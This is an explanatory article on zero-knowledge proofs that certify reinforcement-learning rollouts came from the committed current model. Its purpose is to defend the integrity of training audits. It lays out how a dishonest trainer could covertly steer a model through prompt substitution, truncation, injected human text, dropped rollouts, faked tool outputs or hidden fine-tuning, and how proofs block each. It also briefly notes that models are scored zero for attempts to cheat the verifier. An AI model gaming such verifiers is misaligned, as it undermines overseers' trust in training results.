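# Proving that reinforcement-learning rollouts were sampled from the current language model

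## Rollouts, token sampling and zero-knowledge proofs

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. For most of training, the developer supplies the text, such as web pages, books and worked solutions. Reinforcement learning, which usually comes last, uses text that the model has just produced. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the developer's software changes the weights to make attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 made the method famous as a way to train models that reason at length before they answer.

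The training text is generated during the run, so an outsider has no dataset to inspect beforehand. If the trainer claims that the model wrote all of it, the outsider must either trust the claim or ask for evidence that no person edited the text and no other model wrote it. A zero-knowledge proof could provide such evidence, because it lets the trainer prove that a computation followed stated rules without revealing the weights.

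### One training step

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). A training step starts with a batch of prompts, such as mathematics problems. The policy generates a group of complete outputs, called rollouts, for each prompt. A batch of B prompts with G outputs each therefore produces B × G rollouts (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*).

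Even a small reinforcement-learning experiment can generate about a million tokens per batch. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) used eight graphics processors to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs that a machine can prove correct. Each batch held 16 prompts with 8 rollouts per prompt, and each rollout could be up to 8,192 tokens long.

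The next step is to score each rollout. Tan's software compiled each program and ran a verifier on it. A program that passed both stages scored 1.0, one that only compiled scored 0.1, and anything else, including attempts to cheat the verifier, scored 0. For other tasks, the scorer may compare the final answer with the known one or use a second model that predicts human preferences.

Success on an easy problem means less than success on a hard one, so many trainers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout's score with those of other rollouts for the same prompt. GRPO calculates a rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the rollout's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of four attempts at one question that score 1, 0, 0 and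 1. The mean is 0.5, so the two right answers have a positive advantage and the two wrong ones a negative advantage. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the right answers and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. If all four attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

The update produces a new set of weights, or policy version, which the trainer copies to the machines that generate text. Verma rightly treats this copying as part of the algorithm. During generation, the software records the probability of each token it picks, and the update later divides the token's present probability by the recorded one. The algorithm tolerates small differences between the two, but rollouts from a much older version or another model make the ratio meaningless, and the training loss would not reveal the problem. Whoever runs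 the training therefore has reason to check which weights produced a rollout, even if no auditor requires it. Some systems deliberately use slightly old rollouts to keep the hardware busy, so "the current model" must be defined before anyone can prove anything about it.

### How a model picks each token

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass a sequence of tokens through a stack of layers. A forward pass is one run of the model over such a sequence. At every position, it produces a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. This repeats until the software draws a special end marker or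 the rollout reaches its length limit.

Two settings change the probabilities before the draw. The first is temperature, T, a number that divides every logit. For token i with logit zᵢ, the probability becomes

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature below 1 favours the likely tokens, and a temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly. The other setting is top-p. The software sorts the tokens from most to least likely, keeps the smallest set from the top whose total probability reaches p, discards the rest, and rescales what remains so that it sums to one. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), an account of randomness in AI agents, uses a toy vocabulary of four tokens with logits 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Under different settings those logits give these probabilities:

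| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 1, top-p 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 | 0.760 |
| B | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 | 0.240 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 | 0 |
| D | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 | 0 |

A token can be drawn by laying the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and choosing the token whose stretch contains a random number in that range. At temperature 1, token A covers 0 to 0.637 and token B covers 0.637 to 0.839, so a random number of 0.7 gives B. Software normally computes these random numbers from a short starting value, the seed. The same logits, settings and random number always give the same token, so one could hope to prove that a draw was honest.

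Reinforcement-learning training tends to use simpler sampling settings than those developers often recommend for using and evaluating their released models, such as top-p 0.95. According to *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026), TRL's asynchronous trainer, slime, prime-rl and SkyRL all sample at temperature 1 and top-p 1 by default, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, while torchtitan defaults to temperature 0.8 and rejects any top-p below 1. These defaults make a proof easier to design, because top-p filtering requires sorting the whole vocabulary at every token.

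*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes random sampling of tokens as the most basic form of exploration in this kind of training. GRPO needs this randomness because, if the software always took the most likely token, all eight rollouts for a prompt would be the same text (rounding errors aside), with the same score and an advantage of zero. But the randomness also gives a dishonest trainer an opportunity to cheat, since several tokens are plausible at many points in a text and a token chosen by hand looks the same as one drawn by chance.

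### Generating in sequence, reprocessing in parallel

Within each layer, an operation called attention lets the computation at one position in the text use information from other positions. Language models add a causal mask, which limits the computation at position t to information from position t and earlier. The software implements the mask by adding minus infinity to the attention score of every later position, so softmax gives those positions a weight of zero.

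*Decode-Branch Transformers* (Liu, Wang and Zhao, 2026) explains why language models generate text more slowly than they process a prompt. The hardware can process all positions in a prompt together in large matrix multiplications, because the text already exists. During generation, the model must produce token 500 before it can start computing token 501. Software keeps certain intermediate values for earlier tokens in memory (the key-value cache) to avoid recomputing them, but each new token still requires another pass through every layer and another read of the weights. Memory access typically limits the speed of generation more than arithmetic does.

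The mask also makes finished text easy to check. Later tokens cannot affect earlier positions, so a single forward pass over a complete rollout gives the logits from which each token should have been sampled. An 8,192-token rollout takes thousands of steps to generate but only one pass to reprocess. Trainers already run this pass in every step because the update needs each token's current probability. Verma notes that it is much less demanding than generation. In theory the recomputed probabilities match the original ones exactly, but Gholipour and colleagues point out that generation software and training software can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights, because their numerical precision and implementation differ.

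Generation takes about half of a training step's time when answers are short and most of it on long reasoning tasks. Gholipour and colleagues collect earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90%. Their own runs came out lower, at 49% on an ordinary workload and 58% on one with long reasoning, which they attribute to shorter responses. Two other measurements fall in between. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports an average of 64% over the first 20 steps of training Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. In *TAILROLL* (2026), generation took 1,946 of the 3,135 seconds in a step whose rollouts could reach 16,000 tokens. Much of the generation time is spent waiting for a few slow rollouts. When *EfficientRollout* timed Llama 3.1 8B, half of the rollouts finished within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last one took about 123 seconds, delaying any trainer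 who waits for the full batch.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A proof of this kind involves a prover, who claims to have carried out a computation correctly, and a verifier, who checks the claim without redoing the work. In reinforcement learning, the prover would usually be the trainer and the verifier an auditor. Thaler (2023) states the basic requirements in the textbook *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier. Soundness means that a false claim has only a tiny probability of passing the check, something like 2⁻¹²⁸ in cryptographic practice. A proof is also zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true.

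Thaler illustrates zero-knowledge proofs with a password. Alice picks a random password and publishes its hash, a scrambled value from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. Later she wants to convince Bob that she published the hash. If she sent him the password, he could impersonate her from then on. With a zero-knowledge proof, she can show him that she knows a password with that hash without revealing anything else. The password is the witness, the hidden data that makes the claim true. For a language model, the witness would include the weights and every intermediate value of the forward pass.

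The prover also needs to bind itself to one version of the hidden data. It can do this with a commitment, a short value that reveals nothing about the data and that the prover cannot later match with different data. A trainer could publish a commitment to the weights before generating a rollout, and every later proof would refer to that value. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a protocol for certifying a model's test score, the auditor chooses the test only after the prover has committed, so the prover cannot pick weights to suit the test.

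Proof systems do their arithmetic in a finite field, for example the whole numbers modulo a prime. Modulo 11, 7 + 8 is 4 and 7 × 8 is 1. Field arithmetic is exact, whereas the floating-point arithmetic of AI chips rounds as it goes. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the prover first rounds the model's numbers to integers or fixed-point values, then expresses the computation as a large set of equations over the field, which the witness must satisfy.

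Field arithmetic also lets a verifier catch a lie with very little checking. In Thaler's example, the lists (2, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 0) differ in one entry, so comparing one entry at random misses the difference two times in three. If each list is instead treated as the values of a polynomial at 0, 1 and 2, and that polynomial is evaluated at all eleven elements of the field, the first list becomes 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 7, 0, 5, 0, 7, 4 and the second becomes 2, 1, 0, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3. These disagree in nine places out of eleven, so one random comparison exposes the difference with probability 9/11. In general, two different lists of n entries agree on at most n − 1 points after this extension. Some proof systems use fields with around 2²⁵⁶ elements, where a single random check would almost never miss one altered number among billions.

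Proofs for neural networks rely heavily on two methods built on this idea, sumcheck and lookup arguments. Sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to a claim at one random point. It takes n short rounds, in which the prover answers random challenges from the verifier. Every entry of a matrix product is a sum, so sumcheck suits the matrix multiplications that dominate a forward pass. A lookup argument shows that every value in a hidden list appears in an agreed table. Provers use it with a table of valid input–output pairs to handle functions that are hard to build from addition and multiplication, such as the exponential in softmax.

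The verifier does not need to be present while the prover builds the proof. A standard technique, the Fiat–Shamir transformation, computes the random challenges by hashing the messages so far, so the prover can produce one file that anyone can check. Most practical systems are technically "arguments" rather than proofs, because a convincing file for a false claim may exist, but nobody has the computing power to find it. According to Xia and colleagues, checking takes milliseconds to seconds, while producing the proof can take orders of magnitude longer than the original computation. They also stress that a valid proof covers only the equations that went into it. For example, a proof that the logits are correct does not show how the token was chosen.

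### Who would want such a proof

*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) begins with a scenario in which an authority tests a company's model for illegal output. The company treats the weights as its property and gives access only through an online interface, so the authority needs some assurance that nobody altered the answers. An auditor of a training run has the same problem on a larger scale, because the outputs run to millions of tokens and have already changed the model.

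An inspector would have an even harder job under a treaty limiting how two states train AI, because each state would want evidence about the other's training runs but would not let its own weights leave its facilities. Secure chips that attest to the software they run are much faster than zero-knowledge proofs, but both states would have to trust the manufacturer, and rivals may not agree on one. A zero-knowledge proof relies instead on cryptographic assumptions that both sides can examine.

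The roles reverse when a trainer buys rollouts from strangers who rent out their computers, with the seller as the prover and the trainer as the verifier. The seller may be tempted to run a smaller or more heavily compressed model and charge for the full one, a risk that Xia and colleagues also see with commercial providers of AI services. Soundness matters more here than keeping the weights secret, because the seller needs the weights to generate the rollouts.

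## What exactly must be proved about a rollout

A proof system checks equations, so the claim that the current model generated a text must be written as a set of equations before anyone can prove it. Cryptographers call this set a relation. It specifies the public inputs, the hidden inputs (the witness) and the conditions that connect them. A valid proof convinces the verifier that the prover knows a witness that meets every condition, but a trainer can still cheat in any way the conditions do not cover.

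*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving language-model outputs, defines a relation for a company that answers customers' prompts. The public part is a commitment to the weights, the prompt, the answer, a random value from the customer, and the decoding settings (temperature, maximum length and stop tokens). A training audit needs two changes to this relation. The tokens can move into the witness, with only a commitment to them made public, because the auditor does not need to read the rollouts. The relation also has to cover a whole batch.

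### The relation

For a batch of B prompts with G rollouts each, the public inputs are:

- commitments to the weights, the prompt list, the seeds and the tokens of every rollout
- the temperature T, the top-p value p, the length limit L, the end marker, and the numbers B and G

The witness contains the weights W, the prompts, the seeds, the tokens and the activations, which are the intermediate values of the forward pass. Take one rollout with prompt x and tokens y₁ to yₙ, and let uₜ be the random number that the seed gives for position t. The relation holds if the witness matches the commitments and every one of the B × G rollouts satisfies

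yₜ = Sample(logits(W, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), uₜ, T, p) for every t from 1 to n

together with a stopping rule: no token before yₙ is the end marker, and either yₙ is the end marker or n = L.

Sample draws a token in the usual way, using uₜ as the random number. The relation has to define Sample exactly, including how it rounds. Solberg's version, which has no top-p step, rounds each token's share to a whole number, so it can never draw a token less than about 1/8,192 as likely as the most likely one.

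These equations describe a finished text but not when, where or how fast it was generated. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh et al., 2026) similarly certifies the finished output instead of encoding the generation loop. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proof system for commercial AI services, states explicitly that a proof shows the prover has a computation that obeys the rules, whichever chip carried it out.

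### The cheats that the conditions block

**Other weights.** Someone who sells rollouts could save money by running a smaller model, and a dishonest trainer could use a model tuned to write in a particular way. The commitment to the weights blocks both if the auditor knows which commitment to expect. Solberg's verifier gets the expected commitment from a public registry, never from the company under test. A training run produces new weights at every step, so it needs a chain of commitments instead of a single one.

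Even an honest rollout may come from more than one set of weights. *RollVerify* (2026) describes a training system that pauses unfinished rollouts, cuts off any part that has drifted too far from the current policy, and resumes from the remainder after the weight update. For such a system, the relation must state which policy version applies at each position.

The claim to be proved must also specify which arithmetic defines the logits. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the probabilities that generation and training software assigned to the same tokens under the same weights. The average gap was small, but for a few tokens it reached 1.0, the largest possible gap, and sometimes the two gave the highest probability to different tokens. Solberg avoids the problem by defining the model in exact integer arithmetic,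 but that integer model must also generate the rollouts. Song keeps the floating-point model and allows for rounding error.

A trainer could **substitute the prompt**, for example by secretly putting the solution in front of a mathematics problem, letting the model answer, and deleting the hint before training. The right model would have sampled every token, but from a different prompt, and the update would treat the answer as a response to the problem alone. The committed prompt list blocks this because the logits at every position depend on the full prompt. Solberg guards against hidden system prompts in the same way, by having the customer independently convert the full text into tokens.

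The choice of prompts also matters. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on rollouts from outside contributors' computers. To keep contributors from picking easy problems or ones they had already completed, the software computes each selection from the contributor's address, the training step and the number of earlier submissions, and a checker can repeat the calculation. A trainer under audit could likewise commit to a dataset and draw each step's prompts by a public rule.

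Changing the temperature can change which token is drawn. In the earlier four-token example, a random number of 0.7 gives token B at temperature 1 but token A at temperature 0.5. A trainer could lower the temperature to suppress unusual answers, or raise it to produce rare behaviour that the scorer will then reward. Because T and p are public inputs, a token drawn under other settings fails the equation if the public settings would have given a different token.

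**Truncation.** Every opening fragment of an honest rollout satisfies the sampling equation, so Solberg adds the stopping rule. Jaghouar and colleagues were concerned about contributors who stop early because long outputs take more compute to generate. A trainer may instead want to turn a failure into a success by cutting a rollout after the model reaches the right answer but before it switches to a wrong one. Deleting an end marker and letting the model continue already violates the sampling equation, because the random number at that position selects the end marker and the text has another token there.

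### Scoring a text and sampling it

The most important cheat is to use text that a person or a stronger model wrote. A forward pass assigns probabilities to the tokens of any text, so proving that the committed model assigns certain probabilities to a text does not show that the model produced it.

Suppose the prompt is "Is 91 prime?" and the model leans towards the wrong answer. It gives "Yes" a probability of 0.65 and "No" 0.30. A person who knows that 91 is 7 × 13 types "No it is not" and adds the end marker, making five tokens. The trainer runs the model over the text and gets the probabilities in the third column below. (All the numbers are invented.)

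| Position | Token in the text | Probability given the earlier tokens | Stretch of the line | Random number | Token drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.30 | 0.65–0.95 | 0.41 | Yes |
| 2 | it | 0.60 | 0–0.60 | 0.52 | it |
| 3 | is | 0.90 | 0–0.90 | 0.17 | is |
| 4 | not | 0.80 | 0–0.80 | 0.88 | composite |
| 5 | (end marker) | 0.70 | 0–0.70 | 0.33 | (end marker) |

A proof of the third column would be valid because the probabilities are correct, and none of them is suspiciously low. But the sampling equation fails at positions 1 and 4, where the random numbers select tokens other than those in the rollout.

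If the person types without knowing the random numbers, the text passes with probability 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70, or about 0.09, which is exactly the chance that the model would have written it. That is not negligible for five tokens. For a text of 1,000 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, the chance is below 10⁻⁴⁵. Knowing the random numbers does not help either. Once the weights, prompt, settings and random numbers are fixed, the first token has only one possible value, then so does the second, and so on to the end. Only one text can pass, and it is the one the model would have generated. (A trainer who could choose the random numbers would escape all this, so the seed needs safeguards of its own.)

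Song uses the term "laundering" for generating text with a model that needs less compute and then running the real model over it. If every token in the result complies with the sampling rule, Song accepts this as legitimate speculative sampling, a way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check. This view is right for rollouts too, because if the rule determines every token, it doesn't matter which model produced the text.

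Existing systems differ in which claim they prove. *zkLLMPoT* proves only a score, which is enough for its purpose because nobody claims that the model wrote the test text. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) aims to let a provider prove the stronger claim that a committed model produced each response. But according to Solberg, Anthropic's system, FlashProve, does not check sampling and would accept a truncated reply as complete. Its default proof checks only that one token is the most likely continuation of the text before it. An optional setting applies a looser test to every token of a stored reply. For rollouts sampled at temperature 1, passing such a test proves only a claim about scores.

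Song's system checks the sampling rule, but by default it tolerates violations in just under half of the generated tokens. Song chose that threshold with cost-cutting providers in mind and says the system may miss small edits to the output. A dishonest trainer who wants to influence the model may need to change only one token, such as the last digit of an answer, to raise a score from 0 to 1. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) found that foreign completions in a GRPO batch can change what the model learns. A training audit therefore needs a tolerance close to zero. This strengthens the case for exact arithmetic, because rounding differences would otherwise make honest rollouts fail.

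### Every rollout in the batch

A trainer can also cheat by leaving out some rollouts, even if all the rollouts it reports were sampled honestly. GRPO computes each rollout's advantage relative to its whole group, so removing one changes the advantages of all the others.

Suppose two of eight rollouts score 1 and the other six score 0. Each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. One of the right answers also contains a remark that the trainer does not want to reinforce, so the trainer deletes that rollout. The remaining right answer now has an advantage of about 2.45 and each wrong one about −0.41. The model learns nothing from the deleted rollout and learns more strongly from the other right answer. Separate proofs that each of the seven remaining rollouts was sampled from the model would all still pass.

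The trainer could go further and generate 80 rollouts for each prompt, then keep the eight that best suit some private purpose. To prevent this, the relation fixes G in advance, numbers the rollouts from 1 to G, and derives each one's random numbers from the seed and its own number. If G is 8, the trainer then cannot include rollout 9 or leave out rollout 5 without being detected. The proof of the weight update must also refer to the same commitment to the tokens, because otherwise the trainer could prove that one batch was sampled correctly and train on another.

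Solberg's relation for batches already works much like this, with one seed for the batch and a separate random number for each sequence and position. It assumes that all prompts have the same length and that all outputs have the same length. This is rarely true of rollouts, so a training version would have to handle the sequence number and the position as separate inputs. Solberg also notes that a company could refuse a customer's requests until a random value suits it. A trainer could similarly discard a whole batch and repeat the step, unless the auditor accepts only one batch per step number.

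Some trainers have good reasons to discard rollouts. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) lists discarding entire rollouts that are too far from the current policy as one of several methods of stabilising GRPO. The relation can allow this if the rule is public beforehand and the proof covers that it was applied to all B × G rollouts. Time limits are harder to accommodate, because a proof about arithmetic cannot show that a rollout was still unfinished after two minutes, whereas an auditor can check a limit of 16,000 tokens.

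### Text from tools

Some rollouts contain text that the policy did not sample. When a model searches the web or runs a program, the software inserts the result into the rollout and the model continues from there. The sampling equation would fail at those positions even in an honest run.

The relation must therefore mark each token as sampled or inserted. Sampled tokens must satisfy the sampling equation, while inserted tokens must match a committed tool output. The model still conditions on inserted tokens when it computes later logits. The trainer must not be free to place the marks, because it could then label any human-written passage a search result. An inserted passage should be valid only directly after the model has sampled a tool call, and it should end where the tool's output ends. As a related safeguard, Song's system tokenizes tool results separately from everything else, so that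 they cannot contain the control tokens that structure a conversation.

Even with correct marks, the tool output may be false. A trainer could invent a search result that leads the model to a desired answer. Song excludes the truth of tool outputs from what the system proves. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) attaches a further proof to each tool output, using either zkTLS, which authenticates data received from a website over an encrypted connection, or a zkVM, which proves that a program ran correctly. These proofs establish where the output came from, but the model will still read wrong information if the website itself is wrong.

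### Would proved probabilities be enough?

Proving only the tokens' probabilities would be simpler, because there would be no seeds or draws to check. Such a proof might be enough, since reinforcement learning can already use text from outside the current policy. Jaghouar and colleagues trained their model successfully by recomputing each token's probability with the policy at the start of the update, even though an older version may have generated the rollout. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* proposes a training objective designed for such data. If good training doesn't require exact sampling, the extra work of proving it may not be worthwhile.

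These methods deal with accidental mismatch, whereas a dishonest trainer chooses the text deliberately. The basic policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, averages the score times the gradient of log π(y) over texts y sampled from the policy π. Suppose a policy has two possible answers, A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and both score 1. When the sampler draws B, the gradient pushes B's logit up by 0.9, and when it draws A, the gradient pushes B's logit down by 0.1. The average change is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0, so honest training favors neither answer. If someone always supplies B, every sample pushes B's logit up by 0.9. A proof that the policy gives B probability 0.1 would be correct, but it would not reveal that B was supplied rather than sampled.

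The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each text's contribution by π(y)/μ(y), where μ is the distribution the text came from. A proof of probabilities supplies π(y) but not μ(y), and text that a person selected may have no known μ. Even if the trainer admitted to always choosing B, so that μ(B) = 1, the corrected push would be 0.09 instead of zero, because there would be no samples of A to offset it. GRPO is only slightly better protected, because it ignores a group whose scores are all equal. A trainer could still fill a group with right answers that share some trait and wrong answers that lack it, and the update would reinforce the trait.

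The correction has weaknesses even in honest runs. *Beyond Precision* (2026) points out that the ratios become extreme on long responses, and that truncating them brings the bias back. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a ratio for one token corrects only the choice of that token given the earlier text, not the probability of that text. According to *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a correction that works for numerical differences can fail for outdated weights, so even an honest trainer needs to know where the mismatch came from.

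Proved probabilities can help an auditor check the arithmetic of an update, but they are poor evidence of where the text came from. A better way to relax the claim is to let the trainer use an older policy version or another declared model, and still require proof that the text was sampled from it. The distribution μ is then known. The trainer can also include human-written solutions by declaring them and marking them as inserted text, like tool output.

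## Committing to each new version of the policy

In reinforcement learning, the policy changes at every update, so each version that generates rollouts needs its own commitment, whereas a company that sells access to a finished model can commit to the weights once. The trainer must publish each commitment before the rollouts begin. Otherwise, the trainer could pick a text, adjust a copy of the model until it was almost certain to generate that text, and then commit to the copy.

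### The cost of a fresh commitment for every version

Sun and colleagues use a commitment scheme called Hyrax, which arranges the weights in a table and turns each row into one point on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add such points or multiply them by whole numbers, but nobody can feasibly work back from the result to the multipliers. For a row with weights 5, 3 and 8, the commitment is

C = 5g₁ + 3g₂ + 8g₃ + ρh

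where g₁, g₂, g₃ and h are fixed public points and ρ is a secret random number. As *zkLLMPoT* explains, without the last term an auditor who guessed a row could recompute C and confirm the guess.

The prover does one multiplication per weight, so the time to commit grows in proportion to the model's size. The commitment contains one point per row, so its length grows only with the square root of that size. Sun and colleagues measured both on one A100 graphics processor with 40 GB of memory. The last two columns below multiply their figures by 300, a plausible number of updates for one run.

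| Model | One commitment | Size | 300 commitments | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 531 s | 7.97 MB | 44 hours | 2.4 GB |
| Llama-2-13B | 986 s | 11.0 MB | 82 hours | 3.3 GB |
| OPT-13B | about 1,270 s | 10.1 MB | 106 hours | 3.0 GB |

Newer measurements show no improvement. *zkLLMPoT* reports 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, also on an A100, or about half an hour for a 13-billion-parameter model.

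A training cluster could handle this work because the rows are independent, so the trainer can divide them among many processors. In *RollVerify*, an average training step for an 8-billion-parameter model took 310 seconds on 32 H800 processors. If the 531 seconds for Llama-2-7B divided perfectly among 32 chips, each commitment would take about 17 seconds, or roughly 5% of such a step. An undivided commitment takes about as long as Sun and colleagues' proof of a single 2,048-token forward pass, and a batch contains hundreds or thousands of rollouts. A trainer with enough compute to prove the rollouts therefore has enough to commit from scratch each time, although the delay comes while the generating machines are waiting to start.

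### Committing only to the change

Hyrax offers a cheaper route because it is additively homomorphic, meaning that the sum of two commitments is a commitment to the sum of the hidden values:

Commit(W + change) = Commit(W) + Commit(change)

If an update raises the middle weight in the example from 3 to 4, the trainer only has to add g₂ and a fresh random multiple of h to the old commitment. Unchanged weights add no terms, so the trainer can skip them.

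Most weights stay the same from one version to the next, at least in the form that the generating machines use. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using GRPO for 400 steps. On average, an update left about 99% of the weights unchanged, and the figure stayed above 98% even in the worst steps. It was also above 98% for versions up to eight updates apart, which is useful for trainers who copy new weights to the generating machines only every few updates.

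Because of rounding, most of the weights used in the forward pass don't change at a given step. The trainer keeps a 32-bit master copy of each weight, but the forward pass uses a 16-bit format called BF16, which rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008. A typical learning rate of 0.000003 moves the weight by about 0.000003 per step, so it might take about 26 steps in the same direction before the rounded value changes. The gradients themselves are dense, with about 99% of the master weights receiving a non-zero gradient at every step.

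If commitment time is proportional to the number of changed weights, committing to an update that changes 1% of Llama-2-7B's weights would take about 5 seconds instead of 531, and committing to 300 such updates would take under half an hour on one A100. This estimate is an inference from two separate lines of work. Miahi and Belilovsky use sparsity to send less data between machines and do not discuss commitments, while Sun and colleagues commit only to a finished model.

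The saving also depends on which numbers the trainer commits to. Committing to the 32-bit master copy would save almost nothing. An exact integer model might save less than the BF16 figures suggest, because its rounding grid is different. Sun and colleagues multiply each weight by 2¹⁶ before rounding, so the grid spacing is about 0.000015. If most weights moved by 0.000003, a fifth of that spacing, about a fifth of the rounded values would change at each update. The commitment would then take a fifth of the work instead of a hundredth. Rounding the weights to BF16 before rounding them to integers would restore the full saving.

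The commitment to a sparse change would be no smaller than the commitment to a full one. In a table with 4,096 columns, changing a random 1% of the entries alters about 41 per row, so nearly every row gets a new point. The auditor still receives about 8 MB per version for Llama-2-7B. The trainer should add fresh randomness to the few untouched rows, or the auditor could tell which rows had not changed. The trainer does not need to prove that the change is sparse, because sparsity only saves the trainer work and the equation holds for any change.

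Combining commitments in this way is an old idea. *Biscotti* (2018), a system in which many computers train a model together without a central server, publishes a commitment to each participant's weight update, then adds the commitments to check the combined update without revealing the individual ones. *Binary Linear Tree Commitment-based Ownership Protection for Distributed Machine Learning* (2024) describes a commitment that the owner can amend at one position without recomputing the whole. This suits a few edits better than reinforcement learning, where changing 1% of a 7-billion-parameter model means changing 70 million weights.

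Some trainers freeze the original weights and train only a low-rank adapter, a pair of thin matrices B and A whose product is added to a large weight matrix W. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 8, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as the full matrix. The trainer can commit to the frozen weights once and to a new B and A at each update. The homomorphic shortcut doesn't save work here, because the product BA is a full-sized matrix with few zeros, and committing to it would take as much work as committing to W. The proof should instead keep B and A separate and cover the computation of Wx + B(Ax) for each layer's input x.

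Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, built a proof system for adapter training along these lines, with Hyrax commitments. For Llama-2-13B, the commitments took 304 seconds and 225 MB for a single training example on an 80 GB A100. These figures cover the intermediate values of the whole training computation, which any such proof must commit to, so they are a poor guide to the time and space needed to commit to the adapter alone.

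### Proving that the new version came from the old one

A chain of commitments shows which weights generated each rollout, but not how those weights were produced. The trainer could secretly fine-tune the model on a set of favoured answers, commit to the result as version 41, and generate the rollouts from it. Every rollout would pass, because version 41 did generate it. The homomorphic equation would not detect this, since it holds for any change the trainer commits to. The auditor also needs a proof that the training algorithm produces version 41 from version 40 and its committed batch.

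Proving that the new weights came from a correct training update is much harder than committing to them. The proof has to cover the backward pass, which computes the gradients, and the optimizer, which turns them into weight changes. *zkLLMPoT* leaves both out because of the computation required. It cites an earlier system, Kaizen, which needs 882 seconds to prove one training iteration of an image classifier with only 10.1 million parameters.

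A full proof would also undo most of the saving from sparse commitments. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps a master copy of every weight and two running averages for it. A proof of the update has to refer to all three, and nearly all of their values change at every step, so committing to them would take about three times as long as committing to the model once. Sparse commitments would still work for the BF16 copy that generates the rollouts, but the trainer would have to prove that this copy is the master copy, correctly rounded.

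Adapters make the problem easier. Liao and colleagues prove the forward pass, the backward pass and the update, but they train on fixed example texts, adapt only one type of matrix in each layer, and use an update rule that consists of additions and multiplications. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) handles AdamW, a variant of Adam, for adapter weights. Its proof of the update grows with the number of trainable weights rather than the size of the whole model, and it folds the proofs for successive steps into one. Neither system proves a GRPO update, which would also have to include the scores and advantages.

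A trainer could instead prove something weaker about the change. *ZKPROV* (2025) commits to the layer-by-layer differences between a base model and its fine-tuned version, and proves that these differences connect the two models. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) goes further and proves that the difference between two committed models is small, sparse or low-rank. Its prototype took 6.2 minutes on a single processor core for GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. At the same rate, a 7-billion-parameter model would take nearly six hours per update on one core, though the work divides easily among cores.

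These limits only partly suit reinforcement learning. Shang and colleagues tested their sparse proof with 100 changed weights in a block, and the proof grows with the number of changed weights. A 1% change to a 4,096 × 4,096 block alters about 168,000 weights. A limit on the size of the change is more suitable, since honest updates are small, but it restricts only how far the trainer can move the model in one step, not the direction. A trainer could still steer the model towards the favoured answers over 300 steps. These limits are a useful extra check on a chain of commitments, but they cannot replace a proof of the update.

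### Rollouts from older weights

In the cases discussed so far, each batch comes from a single version of the policy. In asynchronous training, one group of machines generates text continuously while another updates the weights, so a rollout may be several updates old by the time the trainer uses it.

*Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at the software company JetBrains. Mellum 2 is a model for programming that has 12 billion parameters and uses about 2.5 billion of them for each token. Its training software collects finished rollouts in a buffer, takes 4,096 of them for each update (16 for each of 256 prompts), and sends the new weights to the machines that generate rollouts. Every token must come from weights at most two training steps older than the policy being updated. The company trained one variant for 500 steps and another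 for 100.

A commitment has to cover all 12 billion weights, even though each token uses only a fifth of them. Computing 500 commitments from scratch would take one A100 a little over five days at Sun and colleagues' rate for Llama-2-13B.

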